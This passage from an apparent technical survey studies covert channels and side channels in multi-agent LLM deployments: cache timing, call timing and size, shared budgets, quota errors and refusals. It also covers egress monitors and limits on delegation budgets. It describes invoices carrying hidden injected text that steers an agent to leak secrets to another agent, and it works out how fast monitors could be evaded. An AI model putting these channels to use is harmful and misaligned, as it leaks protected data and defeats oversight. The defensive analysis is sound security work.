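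The practical danger is smaller than these results might suggest. A fast response only confirms a prompt the attacker has already guessed. Gu and colleagues tried and failed to recover prompts one token at a time, because they could not reliably detect one additional cached token and a single wrong token makes every later guess wrong. Repeating a measurement helps little, since the attacker's own first attempt puts the guess in the cache. Detection also fell to chance for short prompts. Gu and colleagues think an attack might be easier if the attacker knows a prompt's template and only needs to fill in a private detail.

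*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) makes the more alarming claim that three earlier attacks reconstructed prompts with 100% success. These claims are compatible, because an attack that succeeds in a controlled setting may fail against a live service. Gu and colleagues describe one of the three attacks as running locally without network delays, clearing the cache between measurements, and needing more than 200 measurements for each token.

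At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues contacted them, and OpenAI ended the sharing between customers that the audit had found in one of its services. The simplest remedy is to give each user a separate cache. Gu and colleagues expect this to keep much of the speed gained from caching, since different users rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. The design in *Governing the KV Cache* achieves the same effect by tying every cache entry to the authenticated user who created it. *Mirage* (2026) describes a compromise in which systems share only the entries they classify as not sensitive. This recovers some performance, but the protection then depends on classifying entries correctly.

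Even if a provider keeps each customer's cache separate, one customer's agents may still share a cache. Gu and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat services shared caches within an organisation, as both companies' documentation stated. If the reader agent and the poster agent use the same company account, a fast response might reveal to the poster agent that the reader agent had recently sent a particular prompt, even though the poster agent's grant excludes the ledger. Gu and colleagues suggest that companies create separate organisations for groups of employees who should not see each other's information. It would make sense to do the same for agents with different grants.

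### Signals in permitted calls

A steered agent can choose what an observer sees, so it does not have to rely on accidental patterns. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticOS*, consider how far an operating system could prevent this. In their design an agent cannot open files or network connections directly. It submits structured requests, and the system checks each one against a manifest that lists the inputs, outputs and tools for the task. Some capability designs leave timing out of their scope, but Zhao and colleagues include covert channels in their threat model and concede that they cannot eliminate them. They list four that remain:

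- **Timing.** The agent varies the interval between calls.
- **Size.** The agent chooses between longer and shorter outputs, all of them legitimate.
- **Presence.** The agent makes a call or does not make it.
- **Content selection.** The agent chooses between acceptable phrasings, summaries or orderings.

The list could be longer, since a shared quota counter can also carry a signal. The poster agent could still make all four choices even if its grant allowed only one page and one type of note.

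Zhao and colleagues propose holding requests and releasing them in fixed time windows, padding outputs to fixed block sizes, and restricting sensitive outputs to templates or lists of permitted values. Limiting the rate of calls would reduce any remaining leakage. They aim to make the channels too slow to be useful, and they warn that fixed windows may increase latency (the delay before a response). Their design, AgenticOS, is conceptual and they report no measurements, so it is unclear how slow the remaining channels would be.

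### How much a signal can carry

For a simple signal, a standard formula gives the answer. Suppose each call carries one of two values, such as a short or a long delay, and the receiver misreads each value with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The capacity in bits per call is

*C* = 1 − *H*(*p*), where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

*H*(*p*) is the entropy of the errors, which measures how much information the noise destroys. The capacity is one bit per call when there are no errors and zero when *p* = 0.5, because the receiver can then do no better than guess.

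Suppose an agent makes one call every 10 seconds and the receiver misreads 10% of them. Then *H*(0.1) is about 0.47, so each call carries about 0.53 bits. At 360 calls an hour, this comes to about 191 bits an hour, and sending a 128-bit cryptographic key would take about 40 minutes. That rate is the fastest reliable one for a two-valued signal, and a practical code would be somewhat slower. An agent that could use more than two distinguishable delays might send data faster.

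Adding random delays helps the defender, but the delays must cause many errors to slow the leak much. If they raised the error rate to 30%, the channel would still carry 43 bits an hour, and sending the key would take three hours. At 45%, the channel would carry 2.6 bits an hour, and sending the key would take about two days. Even then, a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a competitor's balance is overdue, needs only one bit.

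A call budget also limits the total information an agent can send through call timing. AgentCap's example token allows 20 calls, which could carry about 11 bits at 0.53 bits each. This protection is weaker if the agent can keep obtaining new tokens.

If a monitor releases messages only at fixed times, an agent can't signal through delays, but it can still signal by choosing whether to send a message. With one slot a minute, each slot is either full or empty, so it carries at most one bit. The agent could therefore send up to 60 bits an hour and would need at least two hours and eight minutes to leak the 128-bit key. This limit counts only whether a message is present, and the agent could send more bits by varying the size or wording of its messages.

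### Measurements of an egress monitor

Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, measured how much covert-channel capacity a set of defences removes. The monitor sits between the agent and the outside world and can rewrite, delay or cancel each outgoing message (egress). It also keeps a running allowance of suspected hidden bits for each destination, or sink, and can hold back suspicious messages when the allowance runs out.

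Metere wrote fifteen programs that hide random bits in text, images, audio or the timing of messages, along with programs that try to recover them. The measure of success was mutual information, the number of bits that the recovered value *Y* reveals about the hidden value *X*:

*I*(*X*;*Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*,*y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*,*y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))].

For a hidden bit this ranges from zero, when the receiver learns nothing, to one.

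Metere prefers this measure to putting the receiver's observed accuracy into the formula for *C*. If a defence has destroyed a channel, the receiver should be right half the time, but in a limited sample it might be right 51.6% of the time by chance. The formula would then give a capacity of about 0.0007 bits instead of zero. Mutual information can also come out too high in small samples, so Metere subtracts a standard correction and treats negative results as zero, though this could also hide a faint but real leak.

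Paced release, which sends messages at a fixed rhythm, was clearly the most effective timing defence, reducing the measured capacity to zero. Rounding send times to a grid left about a fifth of the channel's capacity. At one message every 10 seconds, a fifth of a bit per message would still amount to 72 bits an hour. Metere's monitor can also add random delays, but Metere describes them as a less demanding complement that reduces the capacity without eliminating it.

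The zero result for paced release applies to an attacker who sends messages faster than the rhythm allows. The monitor keeps messages at least one interval apart, but an agent can still lengthen the gap by holding a message back. Metere acknowledges that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send. Over many intervals those bits add up, as in the example with one slot a minute.

With every defence active, the measured capacity of all the text channels was zero. By default, the monitor alters messages only where this is unlikely to disturb legitimate ones, and it reduced capacity by 60.2% on average. Paced release is off by default because it causes delay. Information encoded in a choice between synonyms passed through the default settings intact, although the monitor flagged it in every trial. In a separate test with 40 trials for each channel, a defence that replaces synonyms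 and grammatical variants with one standard form reduced the capacity of four such channels to zero.

These results are promising but limited. Metere's company, Enclawed, makes the product that contains the monitor, and Metere wrote both the attacks and the defences. The main text tests used only 20 trials for each channel. A monitor that detects 20 hidden messages out of 20 could still miss about one in seven in the long run. A score of zero means only that the receiver tested recovered nothing, and a better receiver might recover something from the same messages. Metere lists message size among the channels but reports no measurement for it.

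### The cost of padding, batching and dummy traffic

Defences against outside observers use extra bandwidth or time, and so far they have provided only partial protection. McDonald and Bar Or tested three of them on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually resistant to them.

| Defence | Average precision before | Average precision after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | extra data with every token |
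| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | a short wait for each group |
| Inserting dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | typically two to three times the traffic |

In McDonald and Bar Or's tests, sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk for most other models. At 50 tokens a second, this would delay the first token of each group by less than a tenth of a second. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro already sent nearly 18 tokens at a time, and the attack still scored 84%. Dummy packets also had uneven effects. They lowered the score of an attack based on sizes alone from 90.0% to 72.1% for xAI's Grok 3 mini, but made almost no difference for Gemini 1.5 Flash. McDonald and Bar Or think random padding probably makes the attack impractical for now, though they expect attacks to improve.

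These scores do not correspond closely to the number of bits leaked. If one conversation in 10,000 is about money laundering, learning which ones they are reveals only about 0.0015 bits per conversation on average, but a hostile government could still use that information to identify a person. Capacity is a better guide when an agent is trying to send a long secret, such as a key.

A message that can take *n* distinguishable sizes can carry at most log₂ *n* bits through its size. The following figures give the calculated overhead and the bits removed for the invoice agents. They assume status notes of 1 to 256 characters, the signalling rate from the earlier example, and 20 genuine calls an hour once the monitor imposes slots.

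| Defence | Capacity before | Capacity after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pad notes to a multiple of 64 characters | 8 bits a note | 2 bits a note | up to 63 extra characters |
| Pad every note to 256 characters | 8 bits a note | 0 | over six times the data for a 40-character note |
| Release calls in one slot a minute | 191 bits an hour | 60 bits an hour | an average wait of 30 seconds, or more if calls queue |
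| Fill the empty slots with dummy calls | 60 bits an hour | 0 | three times as many calls |

The last row holds only if the observer cannot tell a dummy call from a real one. The system would have to generate the dummies itself, since an agent that controlled them could use them to signal. If the provider charges by usage, the company would also pay for 40 dummy calls an hour.

Dummy traffic does not work on the supplier page, where the observer reads the notes. A dummy note that said "paid" would be false, and one that said "no change" would show that the slot was empty. If the only permitted words are "paid", "pending", "disputed" and "rejected", each slot has five possible outcomes, including no note, and can carry up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. At one slot a minute, that is 139 bits an hour, enough to leak a 128-bit key in about 55 minutes even when the template and the fixed timing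 work as intended. At one slot a day, leaking the key would take about 55 days. Suppliers could probably accept daily updates, but an agent that answers questions while somebody waits would be useless with that delay.

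## Budgets, quotas and error messages as information channels

A call budget limits how much an agent can signal through timing, and Zhao and colleagues include budget management among their remedies for covert channels. But a budget that several agents share can also carry information, because one agent can change what remains and another can observe the change. Storage quotas, bills and refusals can leak information in similar ways. A company that adds a limit for safety may therefore open a new channel between agents it meant to keep apart.

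### Signalling through a shared balance

Suppose the company stops the reader agent from sending messages to the poster agent, but they still share an account with the metered provider. The account starts each hour with 100 credits, and each call uses one credit. Both agents can see the balance so that neither starts a job it cannot finish. Hidden text in an invoice instructs the reader agent to spend one credit for each day that a competitor's payment is overdue. If the payment is 37 days late, the reader agent makes 37 calls and the poster agent sees a balance of 63. The agents' grants allow both the calls and the balance check.

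The balance can take 101 values, from 0 to 100, so one reading carries at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. At one reading an hour, sending a 128-bit key would take 20 hours and about 1,000 credits. If the poster agent can check the balance more often, the reader agent can use fewer credits by spending one to signal a one and none to signal a zero. The key then takes 128 readings but only about 64 credits, which fits within a single hour's allowance, so a spending cap does little to limit the leak.

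Other users of the account add noise. If the orchestrator makes 0 to 10 calls an hour, the reader agent can space its values 11 credits apart. This leaves nine values that the poster agent can always distinguish, or 3.2 bits per reading. *A Covert Queueing Channel in FCFS Schedulers* (2017) analyses a similar channel in computer networking, between two users who have no direct link but share a scheduler that handles packets in order of arrival. The delays they observe are correlated, so one can signal to the other. The paper also analyses how a third user's traffic affects the signalling rate.

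The balance can leak information without any hidden text. If the reader agent makes one call for each disputed invoice, anyone who can see the balance can estimate the number of disputes. A bill reveals similar information more slowly. A monthly total between $0 and $1,000, stated to the cent, can take 100,001 values and so carries at most 16.6 bits. Rounding it to the nearest ten dollars reduces the maximum to 6.7 bits. An itemised bill that lists the time and size of every call could reveal far more.

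### Learning the balance from errors

The company could hide the balance and show only a "limit reached" error. Each attempt would then reveal at most one bit, because the call either succeeds or fails. But the poster agent could still learn the balance by counting how many calls succeed before the provider refuses one.

If calls have different costs and the provider refuses any call that costs more than the remaining balance, seven attempts are enough. The poster agent requests calls costing 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 credits, in that order. Each success or refusal gives one binary digit of the balance. For example, with 63 credits left, the provider refuses the first call and accepts the other six. Both methods use up the whole balance, so the company would probably notice if the poster agent did this every hour.

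*The Meaning of Memory Safety* (2017) describes a similar problem inside ordinary programs. In theory, data that a program cannot reach should not affect what it does, but on a real machine that data still takes up memory and can cause a later request for memory to fail. Stopping a program as soon as it runs out of memory does not fully solve this, because most programs produce output as they run and can use it to communicate exactly how much memory caused the error. Agents also produce output as they work, so stopping one at its limit would leave the same channel open.

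### A shared record in a model gateway

*Cooldown Landmines* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which one customer's refused requests changed what another customer saw. It studied LiteLLM, a gateway that gives many customers a common interface to a pool of model servers. Each customer has a separate quota, but when a server fails or reaches its limit, LiteLLM writes a cooldown record shared by all customers and briefly stops sending requests to that server.

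Gao and colleagues found that a customer could create such a record without contacting the server. They used up the attacker's allowance of one request a minute, then sent two more requests that named the victim's two main servers. LiteLLM rejected both requests but put both servers into cooldown, and the victim's next request went to a backup server. When the rejected requests named no server or an unknown one, the victim's route did not change.

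The experiment tested disruption, but the same steps could send a message. The sender would name real servers to signal a one and unknown servers to signal a zero. The receiver would check which server answered, which LiteLLM's response headers can reveal. The sender would need to know the servers' identifiers, which the experimenters supplied to their attacker. With the test's 20-second cooldown, the channel could carry about 180 bits an hour if every signal arrived correctly, and a 128-bit key would take 43 minutes. This rate is a calculated limit because Gao and colleagues did not try to send a secret. The figures for balances and bills are also calculated limits, not measurements from an attack.

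One proposed remedy keeps a separate cooldown record for each customer when a server reports that it has reached its rate limit. In a test, an attacker triggered cooldowns with ordinary traffic. After the servers had recovered, the original software still sent 54 of the victim's 60 requests to a backup, while the modified software sent none. The drawback is that the software no longer uses one customer's failed requests to steer other customers away from an overloaded server. With 64 customers and overloaded servers, the median number of requests that reached the servers rose from 15 to 209.

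Separate records for each customer do not remove every signal. Customers still share records of other faults, such as server crashes. If they also share server capacity, one customer can use it up and cause another's request to fail.

### Storage limits and silent eviction

A storage quota can also carry information from an attacker to an agent. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a long-term memory for agents, meant to keep hidden, untrusted text from influencing their actions. PerMIT puts all tool results and pasted text in an untrusted store. A separate model without tools searches the store, and the main agent receives only a handle, which stands for the text without revealing it. The agent can read the text only after a user or a verifying model approves it.

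An attacker who controls a tool's output also controls how much text goes into the store. If the agent saw an error whenever the store was full, the attacker could send it a signal by filling the store or leaving room. For example, a supplier could attach thousands of pages to an invoice, and the resulting error could change the agent's next step even though the agent had read none of them.

PerMIT's proofs treat the store as unlimited. For real systems, Jiang and colleagues add a rule that a quota on the untrusted store must delete entries without notifying the agent (silent eviction) and never return an error that the agent can see. The proofs do not enforce this rule, so the protection depends on whoever installs the system.

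PerMIT applies the same principle to other failures. The agent receives the same kind of handle whether a search succeeds, finds nothing, crashes or exhausts its own budget. If the agent passes an empty handle to a tool, the call stops and the user sees a notice that there is no value, but the agent receives the same rejection as if the user had refused.

Silent eviction can make honest users lose data without knowing it. If the store evicts a genuine invoice, a later summary of the stored invoices will leave it out, and neither the agent nor the user may realise that the reconciliation is incomplete. An attacker could also cause the loss deliberately. If the store deletes its oldest entries first, a flood of worthless text will push out the real invoices without triggering the visible error that would have exposed the attack. Text that the user has already approved is safer, because PerMIT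 keeps a separate trusted copy of it.

*MMLA* (2026), another design for an AI system's memory, is much stricter about silent loss. The system may replace a whole entry when a table is full, but it may not silently shorten an entry in a way that changes its meaning. It also may not silently drop a name from an access list, because the omission could grant or deny access. It must issue a receipt even when it drops an optional alias for an entry.

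The two designs are easier to reconcile if the receipt goes to the owner instead of the agent. PerMIT's rule forbids only errors that the agent can see, and PerMIT already keeps a log for the owner that records the outcome of deletions the agent requests. Recording evictions in the same log would warn the owner without reopening the channel. An owner who never checked the log would still lose the data without knowing it.

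### Probing through refusals

A refusal can reveal a secret when the policy depends on that secret. Suppose the company excludes suppliers under fraud investigation from the reader agent's grant. If the agent asks to open the files of 20 suppliers, it can tell from the refusals which suppliers the company is investigating, even though the permission check worked correctly every time and the agent never read an excluded file.

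The threat model in *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) includes probing by an adversary who can see which actions succeed or fail. The paper's proposed monitor checks six conditions, which cover the agent's identity, its scope and budgets, the task's context, any required approval, the audit log and the session's declared purpose. When an agent probed for permitted resources and actions in a test, the monitor enforced the boundaries.

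That result is reassuring about access but provides little evidence about secrecy, since an agent can learn where a boundary lies without crossing it. Muruaga also acknowledges that the main test of a compromised model does not cover adversaries who adapt to the monitor's feedback.

The wording of a refusal also affects how much information an attempt can carry. If the monitor only allows or refuses, each attempt carries at most one bit. If it also names which of the six conditions failed first, there are seven possible outcomes, and an attempt can carry up to log₂ 7 bits, or about 2.8.

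Refusals can also reveal what other agents have done. Muruaga's monitor keeps a history for each session and blocks forbidden combinations of actions. Suppose one rule forbids posting to the supplier page after any agent in the session has opened the payroll records. The reader agent could open the records to signal a one or leave them closed to signal a zero, and the poster agent would learn the bit from whether the monitor refused its next note. The rule stops the poster agent from publishing salaries, but it also creates a channel that a monitor without a history would not have. Because neither agent can erase the history, the rule can carry only about one bit per session.

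Budgets that follow a delegation chain can also reveal what earlier agents have done. In Muruaga's design, a delegated agent inherits the amount that its parent has already consumed, and the proof that potential damage never grows along the chain depends on this. In one test with a limit of two transfers, the monitor blocked the third. If a delegated agent knew this limit and its first transfer failed because of it, the agent could conclude that the agents above it had already made two transfers.

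### What each remedy hides and wastes

The limits below are calculated for the invoice account and assume one balance reading an hour unless otherwise noted. The last row applies to refusals by a monitor with six conditions.

| Remedy | What the poster agent can still learn | What it wastes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 bits an hour | nothing |
| Separate quotas of 50 credits | nothing about the reader agent's spending | credits that one agent needs and the other leaves unused |
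| Balance rounded down to a multiple of 25 | 2.3 bits an hour | up to 24 credits that the agents cannot plan to use |
| Exact balance once a day | 6.7 bits a day | work that an agent starts and cannot finish |
| One message for every refusal | 1 bit per attempt, down from 2.8 | attempts by honest agents that cannot tell what went wrong |

Rounding and delayed reporting protect only the displayed balance. They may be enough against an employee who sees a billing page but cannot make calls. If the poster agent draws on the same quota, it can still find the balance by spending credits until the provider refuses a call. Rounding also fails near a boundary, where a single credit can change the displayed figure from 50 to 25. Delay helps only if it makes reports less frequent, because an hourly balance that arrives a day late still carries 6.7 bits an hour.

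Separate quotas close the channel more completely, unless the provider also applies a common limit to the whole account. If each agent has a quota of 50 credits, but the reader agent needs 70 and the poster agent needs five, the reader agent stops at 50 while 45 of the poster agent's credits go unused. The company could let each agent borrow the other's unused credits, but a successful loan would reveal that the other agent had credits to spare. As with prompt caches, a reasonable compromise is to share quotas only among agents with the same grant.

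Uniform refusals are hardest on honest agents. An agent that receives the same message for an expired token, a forbidden file and an exhausted budget cannot tell whether to renew the token, give up or wait. PerMIT has a related problem because the agent receives one decision for a whole batch of stored items. Separate decisions for each page would reveal how many pages an attacker had caused, but a single decision means that one poisoned item forces the user to reject the whole batch.

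PerMIT allows a distinct failure message when the cause depends only on the agent's own requests and on trusted data that the agent is already allowed to see. The same principle would help with quotas. If the poster agent has its own quota, the balance depends only on that agent's calls, so the provider can show it the exact balance without revealing anything about the reader agent.

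## How delegation multiplies the load on a service provider

Separate quotas stop agents from signalling through a shared balance, but the quotas add up. If the invoice company allows each of 100 agents ten calls, the metered provider may receive 1,000 calls, all of which pass the permission check. Delegation makes the total hard to predict because the agents decide how many helpers to create.

### The sum over a delegation tree

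AgentCap requires a child's budget to be no larger than its parent's (*b′* ≤ *b*). An orchestrator with ten calls can therefore give ten calls to each of five workers, and each worker can do the same with five helpers of its own.

Let *b* be the budget of every agent, *f* the number of children that each agent creates, and *d* the number of generations below the first agent. Generation *k* has *f*ᵏ agents, so for *f* greater than one the total number of permitted calls is

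*b*(1 + *f* + *f*² + … + *f*ᵈ) = *b*(*f*ᵈ⁺¹ − 1) / (*f* − 1).

With a budget of ten calls, the totals are:

| Children per agent | One generation | Two generations | Three generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 70 | 150 |
| 5 | 60 | 310 | 1,560 |
| 10 | 110 | 1,110 | 11,110 |

Ordinary business use can produce a tree of this size. A company with five regions, five suppliers in each region and five invoices from each supplier would reach 1,560 calls if it gave each region, supplier and invoice its own agent. Expiry times squeeze the calls into a shorter period, because a child token must expire no later than its parent. If the first token lasts five minutes, the provider could receive 312 calls a minute instead of two.

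Giving each generation a smaller budget only partly limits the load. If every agent gives each of its children half its own budget, rounded down, the budgets are 10, 5, 2 and 1. The agents in the tree with five children per agent can still make 210 calls in total.

To limit the whole tree to ten calls, however many agents it contains, each agent must deduct the budgets it gives its children from its own. Its own calls and its children's budgets together then never exceed the budget it received.

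### What AgentCap and AIP count

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao state that AgentCap's gateway checks a token's remaining budget, but they do not say whether a child's calls reduce the parent's balance. The delegation check compares a child with a snapshot of its parent's limits, which does not by itself count later spending. How the gateway counts calls affects the number of payments allowed as well as the load. The banking policy in the paper allows one call for each token that can send money. If the gateway counts each token separately, a supervisor that delegates this token to five workers has allowed six payments. Other rules, such as the recipient check, would still apply to each one.

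In the Agent Identity Protocol, a budget is a ceiling for an individual token, not a running balance, as Prakash explains in *AIP* (2026). An agent that delegates adds a signed block to its token, naming the new holder and narrowing the tools, budget or expiry. When the new holder calls a tool, the verifier checks that the declared budget is not negative, but does not subtract earlier spending. Agents may report their costs in a final block for auditors. Prakash leaves enforcement of the total to the software that runs the agents.

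In one of Prakash's examples, an orchestrator with a $5.00 budget gives a research agent a budget of $0.50. The orchestrator could give 100 research agents $0.50 each, and all 100 tokens would be valid even though their budgets add up to $50. Unless the surrounding software keeps a tally of spending, even one research agent could spend more than its $0.50.

AIP rejected all 600 attacks in Prakash's security test, but this result provides little information about load because none of the six types of attack used many valid tokens at once. The types included using a tool outside the grant, delegating too deeply and altering a token.

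Muruaga's design is closer to a running total, because trusted infrastructure tracks a ceiling on computing cost and each delegated agent starts with its parent's consumption already counted. However, the definition describes a single chain from a person to the last agent, while an orchestrator with five workers forms a tree. If each worker received its own copy of a record with one call left, the five could make five calls. To prevent this, the infrastructure would have to keep one shared record.

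### Offline tokens and a shared total

Agents that share a budget can overspend it even if each one checks its own spending correctly. In an example from *Global Coherence* (2026), two agents share a budget of 10 and have spent nothing. If each then spends 6, both pass their own checks, but the total is 12. The remedy is either a ledger that checks the total or separate quotas that add up to 10.

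A ledger conflicts with one of the main attractions of capability tokens, which is that agents can delegate them without contacting a central service. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a format for such tokens to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The June 2026 draft, which replaced one from March, expires on 17 December and is still an individual's proposal, not an adopted standard.

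In both versions, a holder can derive a narrower token offline, and an enforcement point (the component that allows or refuses a call) can verify the whole chain with the first issuer's public key. Niyikiza argues that contacting an authorisation server at every delegation would be impractical for agents that make calls in quick succession, work across organisations or have unreliable connections. The March version adds that the issuer does not need to store or track the derived tokens. The issuer therefore may not know how many exist.

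The tokens in the March version specify tools, limits on their arguments, an expiry and a maximum delegation depth, but not a maximum number of calls. Niyikiza acknowledges that they do not restrict how often an agent makes a permitted call, and recommends rate limits and monitoring for that purpose. A company could add its own top-level budget field, but verifiers that do not recognise it must ignore it.

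Even if every verifier supported a budget field, it would not limit the total number of calls. If four enforcement points accepted the same token and kept separate counts, a budget of ten would permit 40 calls. At 40 calls each, the tree of 156 agents could make 6,240.

Splitting the budget offline has a different weakness, which is that an orchestrator can give out more calls than it has. An orchestrator with ten calls should give five workers no more than two each, but it could sign two-call tokens for six workers or for 60. A verifier sees only the chain from the first issuer to the agent making the call, and that chain shows a proper reduction from ten to two however many other workers received tokens. Digital cash has the same problem, known as double spending, because a copy of a signed coin looks as valid as the original.

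Neil (2026), replying to Niyikiza on an IETF mailing list, observed that creating a derived token removes nothing from the parent token, which remains valid. Neil was asking what would stop an agent from reusing the parent, but the observation also explains why the budgets can multiply.

Some actions need a shared record even in Niyikiza's design. Each call carries a signed proof that is usable for about a minute. For payments, deletions and other irreversible actions, enforcement points must record the proofs they have accepted so that nobody can use one twice, and full protection requires sharing that record across the deployment. A company that already does this could keep a call counter in the same place, so a global limit would add relatively little to its enforcement points' dependence on shared data.

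A mixed design seems the most practical. Tokens could establish offline what an agent is allowed to do, while an online service counts how often agents do it. The IETF's *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), another draft for offline delegation, describes its method as complementary to an online delegation server.

### Counters, split budgets and reservations

With an online counter, every enforcement point checks one shared record before allowing a call. Checking the total and subtracting the call from it has to be a single step, since two simultaneous requests might otherwise both use the last credit.

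The delay from checking a counter is probably acceptable for most agents. In Prakash's test, a delegated task took 2.7 seconds on average, nearly all of it spent on two calls to the model Gemini 2.5 Flash. A counter that took 20 milliseconds to answer would add less than 1%. The test had only ten runs on one machine, but the difference is large enough that the counter's availability is a bigger concern than its speed. If the counter is unreachable, an enforcement point must either refuse calls or stop enforcing the limit.

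Splitting the budget between agents in advance removes the need for contact at every call. *Concordat* (2026), a system for structuring work between agents, subtracts a child agent's allowance from its parent's, so the agents cannot spend it twice. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with 10 credits could "give" a child −5 and end up with 15. The next version fixed this.

Budgets often cover several resources, and an agent that delegates must subtract what it gives away from each one separately. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) represents a budget as a list of whole numbers and defines subtraction only when no entry would become negative. Suppose an agent has 100 calls and 500 cents and gives a child agent 60 calls and 200 cents. It then has 40 calls and 300 cents, so it cannot give 60 calls to a second child even though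 it still has money.

The main drawback of splitting an allowance, as with separate quotas, is that some of it may go unused. *L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents that create other agents, reduces this waste by having parents lend budget to their children. It refuses a loan larger than the parent's remaining budget and returns the loan when the child retires. But only the unspent part should be returned. If a child spends all ten credits it borrowed and the parent still gets ten back, the parent can lend them to another child, and total spending can exceed the original budget. The budget limit proved for L3M covers one batch of loans at a time, so it does not rule out this overspending across successive batches.

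Reservation handles calls whose resource use is unknown until they finish. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that reserves the maximum a call might use, makes the call, and then replaces the reservation with a charge for the measured amount. It applies every charge to the acting process and all its ancestors, so a hundred children cannot together exceed a limit on their common parent. The rule *b′* ≤ *b* does not guarantee this.

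When a call may have reached the provider but no result comes back, Agent libOS charges the full reservation unless it has a better measurement. This protects the budget but can stop useful work. Suppose an account has 100,000 tokens of model text, and each call reserves 20,000 but normally uses 2,000, so only five calls can run at once. If all five lose their connections, their reservations use up an account that could have covered 50 normal calls.

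Zhang also warns that the runtime counts logical calls rather than physical requests, and one logical call can include several attempts to reach the provider. If the runtime tried each call up to three times, a budget of ten calls could result in 30 requests to the provider.

| Method | When agents need the shared record | What may go unused | What happens if the record is unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
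| Online counter | before every call | nothing | calls stop, or the limit lapses |
| Budget split in advance | when dividing or returning a budget | the shares of less active agents | agents continue until their shares run out |
| Reservation | before and after every call | the difference between maximum and actual use, until settlement | new calls stop and open reservations stay in place |

Companies can combine these methods. A central counter could allot calls to each enforcement point in batches of ten, which would reduce contact with the counter by about 90%. If the counter went down, work would stop only after the current batches ran out. Each enforcement point could leave at most ten calls unused.

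### Overload without an attacker

A provider can become overloaded even if every customer enforces its total correctly. Suppose the metered provider can handle 1,000 requests a minute and has 200 customers, each limited to 20 requests a minute. Together the limits allow 4,000 requests a minute, which is reasonable while customers average two a minute and rarely peak together.

At the end of the month, 60 customers might reconcile their invoices at the same time. At their limits they would send 1,200 requests a minute, so the queue would grow by at least 200 a minute. After ten minutes a new request would wait about two minutes. The provider could not solve this by revoking a token, because all 60 customers would be using the service as agreed. Agents make such peaks more likely if many of them start on the same schedule or respond to the same event.

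Service also deteriorates before demand reaches capacity. In the simplest queueing model, which has one server and random arrivals and service times, the average time from a request's arrival to its completion is

*W* = 1 / (*μ* − *λ*),

where *μ* is the number of requests the server can complete per minute and *λ* is the number that arrive. With a capacity of 1,000 a minute, the average is 0.12 seconds at 500 requests a minute, 0.6 seconds at 900 and 6 seconds at 990. A modest increase in traffic near the limit can therefore make a service seem broken.

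Retries can then prolong the overload. If agents give up after one minute and try again, a provider with a two-minute queue spends its time on requests the agents have already abandoned, while the new attempts join the same queue.

### Limits at the provider

A provider can limit requests by giving each customer credits at a steady rate and capping how many they can save. Each request uses one credit. If credits arrive at a rate *r* and the customer can save up to *B*, the provider accepts at most *B* + *rt* requests from that customer in any period of length *t*. With ten credits a minute and a cap of 20, that is at most 70 requests in five minutes. Saved credits allow short bursts of requests, which suits agents that work in stages.

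Who shares a limit is more important than the exact numbers. A limit on each agent fails in the same way as a copied budget, because an orchestrator can raise the total by creating more agents. In AIP, an orchestrator can give a temporary agent a new identity by generating a key, without registering it anywhere. A provider should therefore apply the limit to the customer at the start of the delegation chain.

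Niyikiza's tokens partly allow this, because a verifier receives the whole chain and can count calls by its first token. But the March version deliberately omits the standard field for the person or service that the token represents. A company with several first tokens could get several allowances unless the provider linked them to one account. Some providers do not identify callers at all. Prakash cites a 2025 scan by Knostic, a security company, which found no authentication on any of about 2,000 MCP servers.

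To protect itself, the provider only has to count the calls it receives, which it can do even if agents delegate offline. Denial of wallet is harder to prevent because a company needs a total across all its providers, which no single provider can see.

Rate limits alone would not solve the month-end problem, because every customer stays within its limit. The provider also needs admission control, which means refusing new work that it cannot finish in time. If the queue already holds two minutes of requests and callers wait only one minute, refusing a new request immediately is better than answering it after the caller has given up. The provider should tell refused agents to wait before retrying, and agents should vary their waiting times so that they do not all return at once.

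A provider can use a fair queue to choose which requests to serve when there are too many. It keeps a separate queue for each customer and takes requests from the queues in turn. Suppose it can serve 1,000 requests in a minute. One customer's tree of 156 agents sends 1,560 requests, and ten other customers with one agent each send 50.

| Method | Requests served for the large customer | Requests served for each small customer |
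|---|---|---|
| Same share of every customer's requests | 757 | 24 |
| Fair queue for each customer | 500 | 50 |
| Fair queue for each agent | 940 | 6 |

The last row shows how delegation can defeat a fair queue. If each agent has its own queue, the large customer gets 156 turns for every one a small customer gets. The small customers would do better with no fair queue. These calculations assume that every request takes about the same amount of work, which is often untrue.

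Treating customers fairly may also conflict with protecting overloaded servers, as in the LiteLLM experiment. A gateway that stops sharing warnings between customers needs another way to reduce the total load.

### Expensive checks at the verifier

A verifier must do some work before it can refuse a request, and an attacker may be able to increase that work. AIP tokens can carry policies in Datalog, a logic language that derives new facts from rules. A complicated set of rules could use up the verifier's processor time even if the token permits nothing useful.

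AIP's Advanced profile limits evaluation to 1,000 iterations, while its Simple profile allows only four fixed kinds of check. Prakash recommends the Simple profile by default and considers that it eliminates the risk. The iteration limit is a weaker protection because one iteration may involve many facts, and Prakash acknowledges that new ways of exploiting the evaluator could remain. Ordinary tokens are quick to verify. In Prakash's Rust implementation, verification took 0.188 milliseconds with no delegation and 0.745 milliseconds after five delegations, so one processor core could check about 5,300 undelegated tokens a second, or about 1,300 that had been delegated five times.

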